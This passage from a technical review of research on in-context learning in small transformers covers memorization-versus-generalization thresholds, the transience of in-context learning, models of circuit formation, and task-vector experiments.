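| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing |
| 182 | 24,900 | In between |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 362 | 28,300 | Ridge regression |
| 724 | 39,900 | Ridge regression |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge regression |
| Unlimited | 150,000 | Ridge regression |

### How the stopping point affects the threshold

If the turning point comes later with more tasks, the apparent threshold depends on when training stops. At step 15,000, the model with 128 tasks was near its best on new tasks and might have been classed as a generalizing model, but by step 150,000 it had become a memorizing one. The models with 182 and 256 tasks were still improving slowly on their training tasks when the runs ended, so longer training might have made them memorize too.

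The rows for 362 and 724 tasks are harder to interpret. These models ended close to ridge regression, but their loss on new tasks was lowest less than a third of the way through training. They may have started to drift away from ridge regression very slowly after that point, or the loss may have been flat, in which case the exact step of the minimum means little.

Raventós and colleagues addressed this problem by testing which direction more data moves a model, rather than where the model ends up. The smaller model's threshold did not change when they trained four times as long. The break in the $M^{0.47}$ pattern also suggests a real difference between models on either side, since above the break the closest step came later than the pattern predicts. But the direction can change during training. Early on, more training would have moved even a model with 128 tasks towards ridge regression.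 The learning rate also fell to zero over the long runs, so the model became less and less able to change. The evidence therefore supports a threshold that is stable over the training lengths they tried, but it does not prove that models above the threshold would never move away from ridge regression.

Carroll and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after step 50,000 and still found models that stayed at ridge regression. Their threshold was far lower, between 128 and 362 tasks, although their models saw a similar total number of sequences. Their models were also shallower and wider, their labels contained less noise, and they classified models by final behaviour rather than by the effect of more data. The threshold therefore has to be interpreted together with the set-up that produced it. The 2025 paper *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* attributes both transience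 and the effect of task diversity to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. Carroll and colleagues explain transience in the same way.

### The range of tasks

Training tasks can be numerous but nearly identical, so Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how different the tasks were from each other. They used weight vectors of length one, which form the surface of a sphere, and trained only on those within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction. These vectors form a cap, which covers the whole sphere when $\phi = 180°$. The researchers then tested the models on vectors outside the cap, up to those pointing opposite the fixed direction.

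The main experiments used inputs with 10 entries, 50 examples per prompt and a 10-layer transformer. With caps smaller than about 120°, the models worked well inside the cap and got worse outside it. With larger caps, they worked about equally well on the whole sphere. With label noise of variance 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

This goes beyond what the best predictor for the training distribution could do. With a cap of 120°, a test task pointing in the opposite direction from the cap's centre is 60° from the nearest training task. Using that training task would give an average squared error of 1, no better than always answering zero. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap can't do better than that, even with many examples, but the transformer's error was very low.

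Goddard and colleagues found the change at about 120° in both three and ten dimensions, although a cap of that angle covers 75 percent of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94 percent in ten. Whether the models generalize therefore seems to depend more on the angle than on the share of the surface covered in training. Models with 2, 3 and 10 layers also changed at the same angle, whereas the threshold for the number of tasks rises with the size of the input and, in small models, with depth.

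Goddard and colleagues then varied the angle and the number of tasks together, training 480 models on 4 to 2,048 tasks each. With too few tasks, the models failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks from a small cap, they handled new tasks inside it but not outside, and with many tasks from a large cap, they handled both. The boundary for generalizing outside the cap ran diagonally, so this generalization depends on both the number of tasks and their range. The researchers drew these boundaries at a fixed level of error and did not test the effect of more data, so their task numbers are not comparable with the threshold of Raventós and colleagues.

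However, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found that transformers may struggle with functions unlike those in training, and that their predictions resemble a function from the training family fitted to the examples. This is compatible with the results on caps, where every task is a linear function, so a model that has learned to fit linear functions in general would succeed. Goddard and colleagues also cite work by Hill and colleagues (2025) in which transformers failed on weight vectors at right angles to all those in training. In that case, at least one direction of the input has no influence on the training labels. Training on a cap of any size avoids this, because every direction influences the labels in some of the tasks.

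### A cause in the data

These experiments are stronger evidence about causes than checkpoints alone, because the researchers set the number or range of tasks themselves. Carroll and colleagues used the same starting weights and architecture in all their runs, so the additional tasks are probably why a model trained on 362 tasks ended at ridge regression while one trained on 128 ended at the memorizing predictor. However, if the total number of sequences stays the same, adding tasks also reduces the number of sequences per task. Raventós and colleagues separated these two changes by adding data at fixed $M$, and found that above the threshold, more sequences per task did not bring memorizing back.

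They also looked for the difference in the weights. A barrier separates two networks' solutions if averaging their weights gives a network with a much higher loss than either. The barrier was low between small models trained on at least $2^{13}$ tasks and models trained on unlimited tasks, but high when the small models had fewer tasks. The models with many tasks thus seem to have found nearly the same solution as models that could not memorize. But this comparison averages entire networks, so it can't show which heads or MLPs account for the difference.

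The comparisons with the two predictors cover only outputs, and Carroll and colleagues caution that their transformers may not follow either predictor on every input. Goddard and colleagues found a hint of how the specialized solution develops. With a cap of 45°, the training loss at first followed that of a model trained on inputs that kept only the component along the cap's central direction. The model apparently learned to use this component first and the others later. They left the development of the general solution to future work.

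The sweeps also don't show what happens inside a model that stops using ridge regression. The model might lose the parts that computed it, reuse them to compare the examples with stored tasks, or keep them while another part dominates the output. All three would produce the same rise in the loss on new tasks.

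## Models of why transformers switch between memorizing and generalizing

A model that memorizes its training tasks can always reach a lower training loss than one that applies a general method, so a theory has to explain why a transformer ever learns the general method and why it sometimes loses it again. One possibility is that the network runs out of room to store the tasks. Another is that the general method forms before the network has finished memorizing. A third is that training favours simple solutions early on and accurate ones later. These explanations make different predictions about how the threshold between memorizing and generalizing depends on prompt length, network size and training time.

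### A race between memorizing and matching

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, used a simple classification task. Before training, they fixed $M$ items, each a random 63-dimensional vector paired with a label of $+1$ or $-1$. Each prompt contained $N = 100$ labelled items followed by a query, which was an exact copy of one of them. A model can recall the query's label from its weights or find the matching item in the prompt and read its label.

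The transformer had one attention layer followed by an MLP. It memorized the labels when $M$ was far below 10,000 and read them from the prompt when $M$ was far above it. Near 10,000, the outcome depended on the random seed, and few runs ended in between.

To explain this, they proposed a simpler model in which the attention layer only matches, the MLP only memorizes, and their outputs add up. Two numbers describe the attention layer: $\beta$, how strongly the query attends to its copy, and $w$, how strongly the copied label affects the answer. Starting from small values, gradient descent changes them at the rates

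$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\bigl(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\bigr), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

Here $c$ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the MLP. The probability $c$ starts at about one half and falls as the MLP memorizes. A memorized label leaves no error to correct, so the MLP can stop the attention layer from learning without sharing any parts with it.

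The equations also show how long matching takes to form. If $w$ starts at zero and we ignore the term $c_2 w$, dividing the second equation by the first gives $d\beta/dw = w$, so $\beta = \beta_0 + w^2/2$. Putting this back into the first equation and integrating until $w$ is large gives

$$2\int_0^{\tau} c\,dt \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\,N e^{-\beta_0},$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which matching forms. With unlimited items, $c$ stays at one half and the left side is just $\tau$. For $N = 100$ and $\beta_0 = 0$, matching takes about 251 time units. It takes 205 if $\beta_0$ is 0.2 and 306 if it is $-0.2$, so small differences in the starting weights matter a great deal.

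With a limited number of items, $c$ shrinks towards zero, and the left side may never reach the required value. In that case, the MLP finishes memorizing first and matching never forms. Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs alone to measure how large the left side can get. This limit was finite for 500 to 50,000 items and grew roughly as $M^{0.7}$. The MLP could thus memorize many more than 10,000 items, so a lack of capacity can't explain this threshold.

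If the limit grows as $M^{0.7}$ and the requirement grows in proportion to $N$, the threshold should grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. This prediction was risky because the measurements on isolated MLPs involved no prompts. In the full transformer, Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41.

They also tested what starts the matching. In an ordinary prompt, the query's label is slightly more likely to be the more common one, which pushes $w$ in the right direction. The theory predicts that without this push, training can end in a solution that doesn't match the query to its copy. When every prompt contained exactly 50 labels of each kind, many runs did fail to learn from the prompt, and the threshold was much higher.

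In this model, in-context learning is transient only under a suitable penalty on the weights. Once matching has formed, memorizing continues but slows by a factor of about $e^{-w}$. Matching persists if $w$ is not penalized, because $w$ keeps growing. A penalty pulls $w$ down, and only the remaining error counteracts it, so $w$ falls back towards zero as the MLP memorizes and reduces that error. The full transformer also lost in-context learning when the researchers penalized the attention weights more heavily than the MLP's.

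This account explains how in-context learning forms in terms of the transformer's parts, but Nguyen and Reddy assumed the separate roles of attention and the MLP instead of deriving them from the transformer. The evidence for these roles is mostly that the predictions came true.

### Speed and capacity in Markov chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for both a speed limit and a capacity limit and traced the circuits involved. Their training sequences came from $M$ Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own randomly drawn table of transition probabilities.

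A model can predict the next state by estimating probabilities from the sequence itself, which works for any chain, or by recognizing which of the $M$ chains produced the sequence. With either method, the model can use just the frequency of each state, or it can also use how often one state follows another. In the sequence A B A B A, for example, frequencies alone favour A as the next state because A is the most common, but pairs favour B because B has followed A every time.

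According to Gibson and colleagues, Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that a two-layer transformer uses each of the four methods, depending on the number of chains and the stage of training. Gibson and colleagues reproduced this result. Training always began with the general method based on frequencies. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model next started to memorize, at first using frequencies and gradually shifting to pairs. With more chains, it switched abruptly to the general method based on pairs. In many of these runs it later drifted into memorizing, as happened in the transient runs on linear regression.

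They traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average. The general circuit is a statistical induction head, which works like an ordinary induction head but averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current state. The memorizing circuit also attends to the previous state in the first layer, but its second attention layer spreads over the entire sequence and computes

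$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$. The average of these vectors, $\varphi_n$, identifies the chain, and the last MLP, $\psi$, combines it with the current state $s_n$ to give the probabilities $\hat\pi_n$ for the next state. When the researchers replaced this average with one from another chain, the model predicted according to the other chain's table.

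To explain how the general circuit forms, they reduced the transformer to an attention-only model with a handful of parameters. Two of these dominate the change: $\delta$, the strength of attention to the previous state, and $\beta$, the strength of matching in the second layer. Before the drop in the loss, they grow at approximately

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N},$$

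where $N$ is now the length of the sequence, $H_N = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1N$, and $F$ and $I$ are positive numbers that depend on how the chains were drawn. $F$ is positive because chains return to the state they were in two steps earlier slightly more often than chance. Averaged over the ten states, this happens with a probability of 10.8 percent instead of 10. Attention to the previous state therefore helps a little before there is an induction head to use it.

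This early benefit comes through a direct path from the first layer to the output. The finished circuit does not use that path, so studying that circuit alone would miss it. To test this account, Gibson and colleagues removed the early benefit by replacing the second-to-last state in each sequence with a random one. In the reduced model, $\delta$ then grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory predicted. The theory also implies that doubling the sequence from 256 to 512 states makes the wait about 1.8 times as long. A small transformer trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum followed this scaling, though the theory does not cover more elaborate optimizers and position encodings.

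Above the threshold of 94 chains, the time the general circuit takes to form does not depend on the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer as chains are added. If the threshold depends on which of the two is faster, changing either speed should move it. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous state roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last MLP the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorizing, raised it about tenfold. The first intervention is especially informative because it changes only the gradients. The network can still represent the same functions, so a threshold set by capacity would not have moved.

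Capacity seems to matter at a much larger number of chains. The time from the appearance of the general circuit to its replacement by memorizing grew roughly as

$$\Delta\tau \propto (M_c - M)^{-2}, \qquad M_c \approx 7000.$$

Ignoring an offset in the fit, the general circuit should last four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and indefinitely with more than 7,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the model memorizes, put the limit at about 5,000. Both limits are extrapolations. The loss was still falling slowly at the end of training, and it is hard to tell from a finite number of runs whether the circuit's lifetime becomes infinite or just very long.

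To find the cause of this limit, the researchers built a network with only the essential parts of the memorizing circuit. Removing a hidden layer from its last MLP cut the number of chains it could usefully memorize by a factor of ten, while adding one to its first MLP made almost no difference. The limit therefore seems to come from the difficulty of turning $\varphi$ into the right probabilities. But when $\varphi$ had at least about 100 entries, as many as a transition table has, and there were enough chains, the same network learned to generalize without an induction head. So how a circuit processes the prompt doesn't by itself determine whether the model memorizes.

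### Strategies that share a layer

In 2023, Singh and colleagues first reported that in-context classification can be transient. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced this transience in a two-layer transformer without MLPs and looked for the parts of the model that change. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character from one of the same two classes. Each of the 12,800 classes kept its label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels or read them from the prompt.

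When the two labels in the prompt were swapped, the model early in training mostly gave the label from the prompt, and later mostly gave the one it had memorized. But it could give the memorized label only if that label appeared in the prompt. The later strategy is therefore a hybrid of memorizing and copying. A head in the second layer attends to the label that the query's class had in training, whichever character that label is next to in the prompt, and copies it.

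Both strategies use nearly the same second layer. The researchers showed this by giving every checkpoint the second-layer weights from the end of training. After the initial plateau, in-context learning rose and fell in these models as it had in the original run. When they instead fixed the first layer at some checkpoint, behaviour hardly changed from then on. In the first layer, each token at first attends to the previous token, as in an ordinary induction circuit, and later in training to itself.

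This model thus loses in-context learning because its first layer changes what it supplies to heads that remain in place. The Markov chain model instead keeps attention to the previous state in its first layer and changes its second layer. When they memorize, the two models reuse different parts of the general circuit.

Sharing a layer also helped in-context learning form. When Singh and colleagues assigned labels at random in every prompt, which made memorizing useless, the model plateaued for a long time. It learned quickly when given second-layer weights from a finished ordinary run. Those weights could have retained something from the earlier period of in-context learning, so the researchers also took weights from a run in which only the hybrid strategy worked. Weights saved after about 10 to 32 million sequences helped, but earlier and later ones didn't. If the hybrid strategy had fully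 formed before the model saw ordinary prompts, in-context learning never appeared.

They summarized these interactions in an extension of the three-vector toy problem used for induction heads:

$$\mathcal L = \bigl(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\bigr)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

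The symbol $\otimes$ stands for all products of the vectors' entries, and asterisks mark the targets. In-context learning uses $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the hybrid strategy uses $d$, $b$ and $c$. The last term penalizes using both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20, which makes $d$ slower to learn. If $\mu$ is positive, perfect in-context learning still leaves some loss, so $a$ grows first and later returns to zero as $d$ takes its place. If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning forms first and remains.

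The researchers therefore changed the data to make matching easier. The matching character in the prompt was normally a different drawing from the query, which makes matching harder than recalling a fixed label. When they used the identical drawing, in-context learning persisted in the small model. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model with MLPs, although ordinary training had not fully removed it in that model.

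This result helps reconcile the study with Nguyen and Reddy's model, in which the circuits are independent and the general solution fades only under a penalty. Their query was always an exact copy of an item in the prompt, and in-context learning persisted under that condition in this study. The toy equation is still only an analogy, because the researchers built the competition into it. The evidence that the parts help and displace each other comes from the experiments that exchanged or fixed weights.

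### Trading loss against complexity

Some explanations of transience refer only to how accurate and how complex each solution is. Carroll and colleagues took theirs from Bayesian statistics, using the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ as the measure of complexity. After $n$ data points, a Bayesian learner's relative preference for the region of weights around ridge regression over the region around the memorizing predictor is approximately

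$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{ridge}}}{p_{\text{mem}}} \approx (\lambda_{\text{mem}} - \lambda_{\text{ridge}})\ln n - (\ell_{\text{ridge}} - \ell_{\text{mem}})\,n,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. If the memorizing solution is more complex but more accurate, the first term favours ridge regression and the second favours memorizing. The first grows with the logarithm of $n$ and the second with $n$ itself, so memorizing must win in the end.

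Suppose the difference in $\lambda$ is 20. If the losses differ by 0.01, the preference changes after about 20,000 data points, and if they differ by 0.001, after about 250,000. More training tasks delay the change because they bring the two losses closer together and should also make memorizing more complex.

The measurements partly match the explanation. Carroll and colleagues found that the gap in loss shrank as $M$ grew. Among models that ended up memorizing, $\lambda$ rose with $M$ and exceeded the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transience began. But above 32 tasks it stopped rising, which the explanation doesn't predict. The researchers suspect that these models only partly approximated the memorizing predictor. Also, the formula describes a Bayesian learner, and no theorem extends it to gradient descent.

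*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. It treats the transformer's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. After $t$ training steps, the weight on the memorizing one is $1/(1 + e^{-\eta})$, with

$$\eta = \gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}}) - \ln 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\bigr).$$

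Here $L$ is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and $K$ is its complexity, estimated by compressing its code and stored data as far as possible. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its $K$ rises with $M$. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the transformer's outputs.

The researchers tested the formula on linear regression, on a version of Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, and on a task of guessing the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. In each case they fitted the three numbers to some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs and then predicted the others, without needing to look at the weights. For linear regression, the average $R^2$ was 0.97 (1 is a perfect fit) across variations in network width, prompt length and task size.

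The formula also predicts when a model should change from generalizing to memorizing, by setting $\eta = 0$:

$$t^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\bigr)}{\gamma\,(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}})}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

This time should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. It did in the urn task, although the last two measured times departed from the prediction. The researchers attribute this departure to the falling learning rate.

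Wider MLPs memorized more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell as width increased. But $\beta$ was fitted separately at each width, so the formula describes the effect of width without predicting it. Neither account identifies a head or an MLP whose formation makes the model change. Networks that store tasks in quite different places could have the same loss and complexity, so the accounts explain when behaviour changes but not how the parts responsible form.

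### Exact results for linear attention

Researchers can calculate exactly how limited data affects a single layer of linear attention. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) simplified the layer so that its prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt. Each feature is an entry of the query multiplied by either an entry of the average of $y_i x_i$ or the average of $y_i^2$. Finding the best weights is then itself a ridge regression problem, which can be solved without following the course of training.

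They solved this problem for very large input dimension $D$, with the number of tasks $M$ and the prompt length growing in proportion to $D$ and the number of training sequences in proportion to $D^2$. As the number of tasks per dimension rises, the layer moves from doing well only on training tasks to doing well on new ones too. $M = D$ is a natural place for this change because, with fewer tasks than dimensions, the training weight vectors span at most $M$ dimensions, and the loss doesn't penalize errors for weight vectors that point outside that span.

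Lu and colleagues report that the scaling with dimension also holds in experiments with full softmax transformers. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues, whose threshold roughly doubled when they doubled the number of input entries and lengthened the prompts to match. But the thresholds differ greatly between studies. With eight input entries, Raventós and colleagues' larger 12-layer model had a threshold of about 16,000 tasks, or about 2,000 per dimension, while in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, also with eight entries, the change occurred between 16 and 45 tasks per dimension.

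One reason for the gap is that a single linear layer can't pick out the stored task that fits a prompt, as the memorizing predictor can. It applies the same matrix to every prompt, so it can adapt only to the directions its training tasks share. It also has no separate memorizing circuit that could form faster or slower than a general one. The proportional scaling may also hold in softmax transformers, but probably through a different mechanism.

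*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* does follow training over time. It fixes the value weights and trains only the merged key-query matrix. Written in suitable coordinates $z_i$ and starting from zero, the weights follow

$$z_i(t) = \frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i}\bigl(1 - e^{-\Lambda_i t}\bigr),$$

where $b_i$ and $\Lambda_i$ are numbers computed from the training prompts. Each coordinate approaches its final value smoothly. There is no initial plateau, because the model doesn't multiply two trained weights together as the earlier derivations did.

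With inputs of 10 entries and 10 training prompts, the layer's training error fell almost to zero while its error on new prompts rose. With 100 prompts, both errors fell. This resembles the change from memorizing to generalizing, but each prompt had its own weight vector, so adding prompts always added tasks. Ten prompts also put only ten constraints on 110 weights, so the layer could fit the answers without learning regression. The model therefore describes ordinary overfitting to prompts and can't show what happens when many prompts share a task.

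### Does the threshold survive unlimited training?

Carroll and colleagues' formula implies that every model trained on a finite number of tasks will eventually memorize, but their models above the threshold stayed at ridge regression until training ended. They did not establish why. They suggest that the runs may have been too short, that the networks may have lacked capacity or become less able to change, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference in this respect.

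The capacity limit that Gibson and colleagues propose would explain why a network never switches to memorizing. If the network can't represent a memorizing solution that is better than the general one, more training won't produce one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* instead predicts that the switch takes a finite time as long as memorizing has the lower loss, though that time can become extremely long when the two predictors nearly agree.

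*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also disputes the finding of Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the generalizing predictor. In the urn task, even models trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorizing. But the paper measures relative distance, which depends on the difference between a model's distances to the two predictors. This measure can move towards memorizing even as the model gets closer to both predictors, for example if its distance to the generalizing predictor falls from 0.10 to 0.09 and its distance to the memorizing one falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The two results could therefore both be correct, even without considering that they come from different tasks.

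Part of the disagreement over speed and capacity comes from using "threshold" for two different boundaries. Nguyen and Reddy's threshold, like the one at 94 chains, determines whether the general circuit forms before memorizing interferes. Raventós and colleagues studied the effect of additional training, so their threshold is closer to the proposed limit at 7,000 chains, where the general circuit stops being temporary. Their threshold rose with the size of the smaller transformer, as a capacity limit would suggest, but not with the length of the vectors in the main model, which is harder to explain by a simple shortage of storage. A regression task with eight weights may need so little space that vector length doesn't limit memorizing.

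A more direct test would repeat Gibson and colleagues' intervention on linear regression, slowing only the gradients of the circuit that computes ridge regression and training for much longer. If the circuit still formed and lasted at the same numbers of tasks as without the slowing, then how fast it forms could not set the Raventós threshold. This test would first require identifying the circuit, which no one has yet done for a deep regression transformer.

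## Task vectors in small transformers trained from scratch

Researchers can test whether a model has identified the task in a prompt without working out its whole circuit. If earlier layers identify the task and later layers carry it out, some activation must pass information about the task between them. Researchers call this activation a task vector if it can make the model perform the task without the examples. The average that identifies a Markov chain in Gibson and colleagues' memorizing circuit plays a similar role.

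### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, introduced a test for task vectors in language models. In the prompt *Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →*, the activation at the last arrow may encode the task, but it may also encode the word *Corn* or a half-finished answer. They therefore replaced *Corn* with an unrelated word, *Plum*, and recorded the activation at the last arrow after a certain layer. Then they ran the model on *Corn →* alone and replaced the arrow's activation after the same layer with the recorded one. This second prompt contains no examples, so the model has to get the task from the inserted vector.

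They tested seven language models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks, such as translation, antonyms and capital cities, and used separate data to choose the best layer for each model. With the inserted vector, the models kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with examples. Without examples or a vector, accuracy was 10 to 20 percent. A vector could also override the examples. When the prompt showed verbs and their past tenses but the vector came from a prompt with *-ing* forms, one model gave the *-ing* form 95 percent of the time.

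This is strong evidence that a single activation can carry a task, but Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the transformer computes that activation. A failed test is hard to interpret because a model may spread the task over several tokens or layers, so that no single activation is enough.

### Whether the representation arrives with the ability

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, followed task representations through training in a 12-layer transformer. (The paper gives the length of the model's vectors as 128 in the main text and 256 in an appendix.) The model learned linear regression on inputs with 16 entries. There were four types of task, and in each type only its own four of the 16 weights were nonzero. A model that identifies the type needs only about four examples to find the weights, while one that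 doesn't may need up to 16. The model's error after a given number of examples therefore indicates whether it uses the type.

In the main run, the activations for the four types overlapped at first, and the model's errors resembled those of a regression over all 16 entries. Then one type separated from the other three in the fifth layer, and the model began to use a four-entry regression. By the end of training, the activations formed four clusters, and the errors matched four-entry regression for every type.

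To test whether later layers use the clusters, Han and colleagues replaced the fifth layer's activations for one task type with the average for another. When there were two clusters, substitutions among the three types that shared a cluster had little effect, but substitutions across clusters sharply raised the error. By the end of training, when the model distinguished all four types, substituting any other type's average raised the error. The number of procedures the model used thus matched the number of task groups it distinguished.

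Han and colleagues conclude that separating the tasks and learning to use the separation depend on each other. There is good reason to expect this, because separating task types in early layers doesn't improve predictions unless later layers use the separation, and later layers can't use it before it exists. The product of weights in the earlier toy problems has the same property. But intervening at two points in training can't show which part began to form first. Supplying the task type from the start, as Singh and colleagues supplied parts of the induction circuit, would be a better test.

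The types were equally difficult, so the order in which the model separated them must come from random factors such as the starting weights. In one of three repeated runs, the error fell at about the same time for all four types. With six types and 24 input entries, the model separated one type after about 100 epochs, another after 200 and the other four after about 300.

The ability can also develop long before the representation. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers on sequences such as *dog cat dog pen cup*. The first three words follow the pattern ABA, so the next word should be *pen*. In *dog cat cat pen cup*, the first three words follow the pattern ABB, so the next word should be *cup*. The answer is in the prompt, but an ordinary induction head can't find it because the current word, *cup*, has not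 occurred before.

Li and Webb's main model had 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. Three heads in its first layer attended from the third word to the earlier word that matched it, and their outputs encoded the pattern regardless of the words. Earlier work had found such "symbol abstraction heads" in large language models. To measure how much a model relied on such a representation, Li and Webb took the difference between the average third-word activations for the two patterns and added it to the activations on a new prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer for the other pattern. As in Hendel and colleagues' test, the vector has to work on words that were not used to compute it, but here the example stays in the prompt.

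With a vocabulary of at least 500 tokens, the flip rate and accuracy rose together. With only 50 tokens, the flip rate was still zero when accuracy reached 95 percent, and it rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. Li and Webb attribute the early accuracy to a solution based on the statistics of individual tokens. On the same 50-token vocabulary, a much smaller model, with two layers and 0.53 million parameters, had a flip rate of 96 percent by the time its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that this model was too small to learn the statistical solution. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show when the representation forms, even when the data stay the same.

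### Three circuits in succession

Unlike these two studies, *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the change into a complete series of attention patterns. It does this for a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, followed by an MLP that chooses the answer. Before training, the researchers created 64 classes of items and three tasks. Each task gave each class a label chosen at random from 32. A prompt showed four items with their labels from one task, then a query that was not among them. To answer correctly, the model had to work out which task the examples came from and recall the query's label in that task.

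Accuracy rose in three jumps, and the attention patterns changed at the same times:

| Phase | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | Query attends to the labels in the prompt | Query attends to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the labels | 100% |

In phase 1, the model does not use the examples. It has learned the query's three possible labels but can only guess among them, so it is right about a third of the time.

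The gain in phase 2 is less obvious, because the model still can't see which label belongs to which item. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler version, in which there are two tasks and every class has a different label. Suppose that a fox has label A in one task and label B in the other. If another item in the prompt has label B, then the fox can't have it in this task, so the answer must be A. With $K$ classes and four examples, the ruled-out label appears with probability $4/(K-1)$, and the model guesses in the remaining cases. Its expected accuracy is

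$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac12\Bigl(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\Bigr) = \frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}.$$

This gives 79 percent for eight classes and 56 percent for 32. Models restricted to the phase-2 attention pattern during training came very close to these values. The experiment shows that this pattern is enough to produce the gain, which a match in the timing of the jumps would not show.

In phase 3, the first layer joins each item to its label, giving the second layer access to the pairs, which identify the task. The final circuit is therefore a plausible source of a task vector, but this hasn't been demonstrated, because the attention patterns and perfect accuracy don't show whether the resulting activation would also work with another query.

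The model also did better in phase 2 on prompts whose labels the researchers had shuffled among the items. They suggest that similar circuits explain why language models often do well even with random labels. They found a related pattern in GPT2-XL, where labels attend to their examples mainly in early layers and the query attends to labels mainly in later ones. This is weak evidence that GPT2-XL developed in the same way, because the two patterns may have formed in any order during its training.

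Which phases appeared depended on the data. With 32 classes, the model tended to skip phase 1. With 128 or more, it went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. This fits the formula, in which the benefit of phase 2 shrinks as classes are added. Making items within a class more varied, which makes their labels harder to memorize, removed phase 2 and eventually phase 1. When one task was much more frequent than the others, the model memorized it first and went directly to the final circuit for the rest.

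A second attention head made accuracy rise more smoothly. One head kept the phase-1 pattern, while the other showed a pattern like that of phase 2 around step 30,000 before reaching the final circuit. Sharp changes can therefore occur inside the network while accuracy rises smoothly.

### Input format and depth

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the extraction test to small transformers trained on linear regression with six input entries. They drew the weight vectors from six clusters. Each prompt began with a special token, followed by alternating inputs and labels. To test for a task vector, they copied the activation at a label to the special token's position in a prompt that contained only a new input.

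In a three-layer model, this gave a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for predictions made without task information. The 1.2 figure fits a standard deviation of 1/4 around each cluster's centre, although the paper gives 1/4 as the variance. With that standard deviation, knowing only the right cluster would leave an error of $6 \times (1/4)^2 = 0.375$. The vector therefore seems to carry some information about the individual task, but too little to recover it exactly.

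Yang and colleagues found no evidence of a task vector when they put an extra token between each input and its label, where Hendel and colleagues had used an arrow. They suspect that language models use the meaning of the arrow, which a small model trained only on regression never learns. The vector was also weaker in deeper models. In an eight-layer model it was almost useless, although the model could still solve the task from examples. The model may have spread the task over several layers.

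*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives a different result for the extra token, using linear attention with an empty token between each input and its label. In some of the weight settings where the gradient of the loss is zero, these empty tokens collect weighted sums of the examples. Trained weights had a similar structure. However, the model's attention can look both forwards and backwards, and its weights were restricted to keep inputs, labels and positions separate. The theorem also doesn't cover how the weights change during training. Together, the two studies suggest that a separator can come to hold a task vector in some architectures but not in others.

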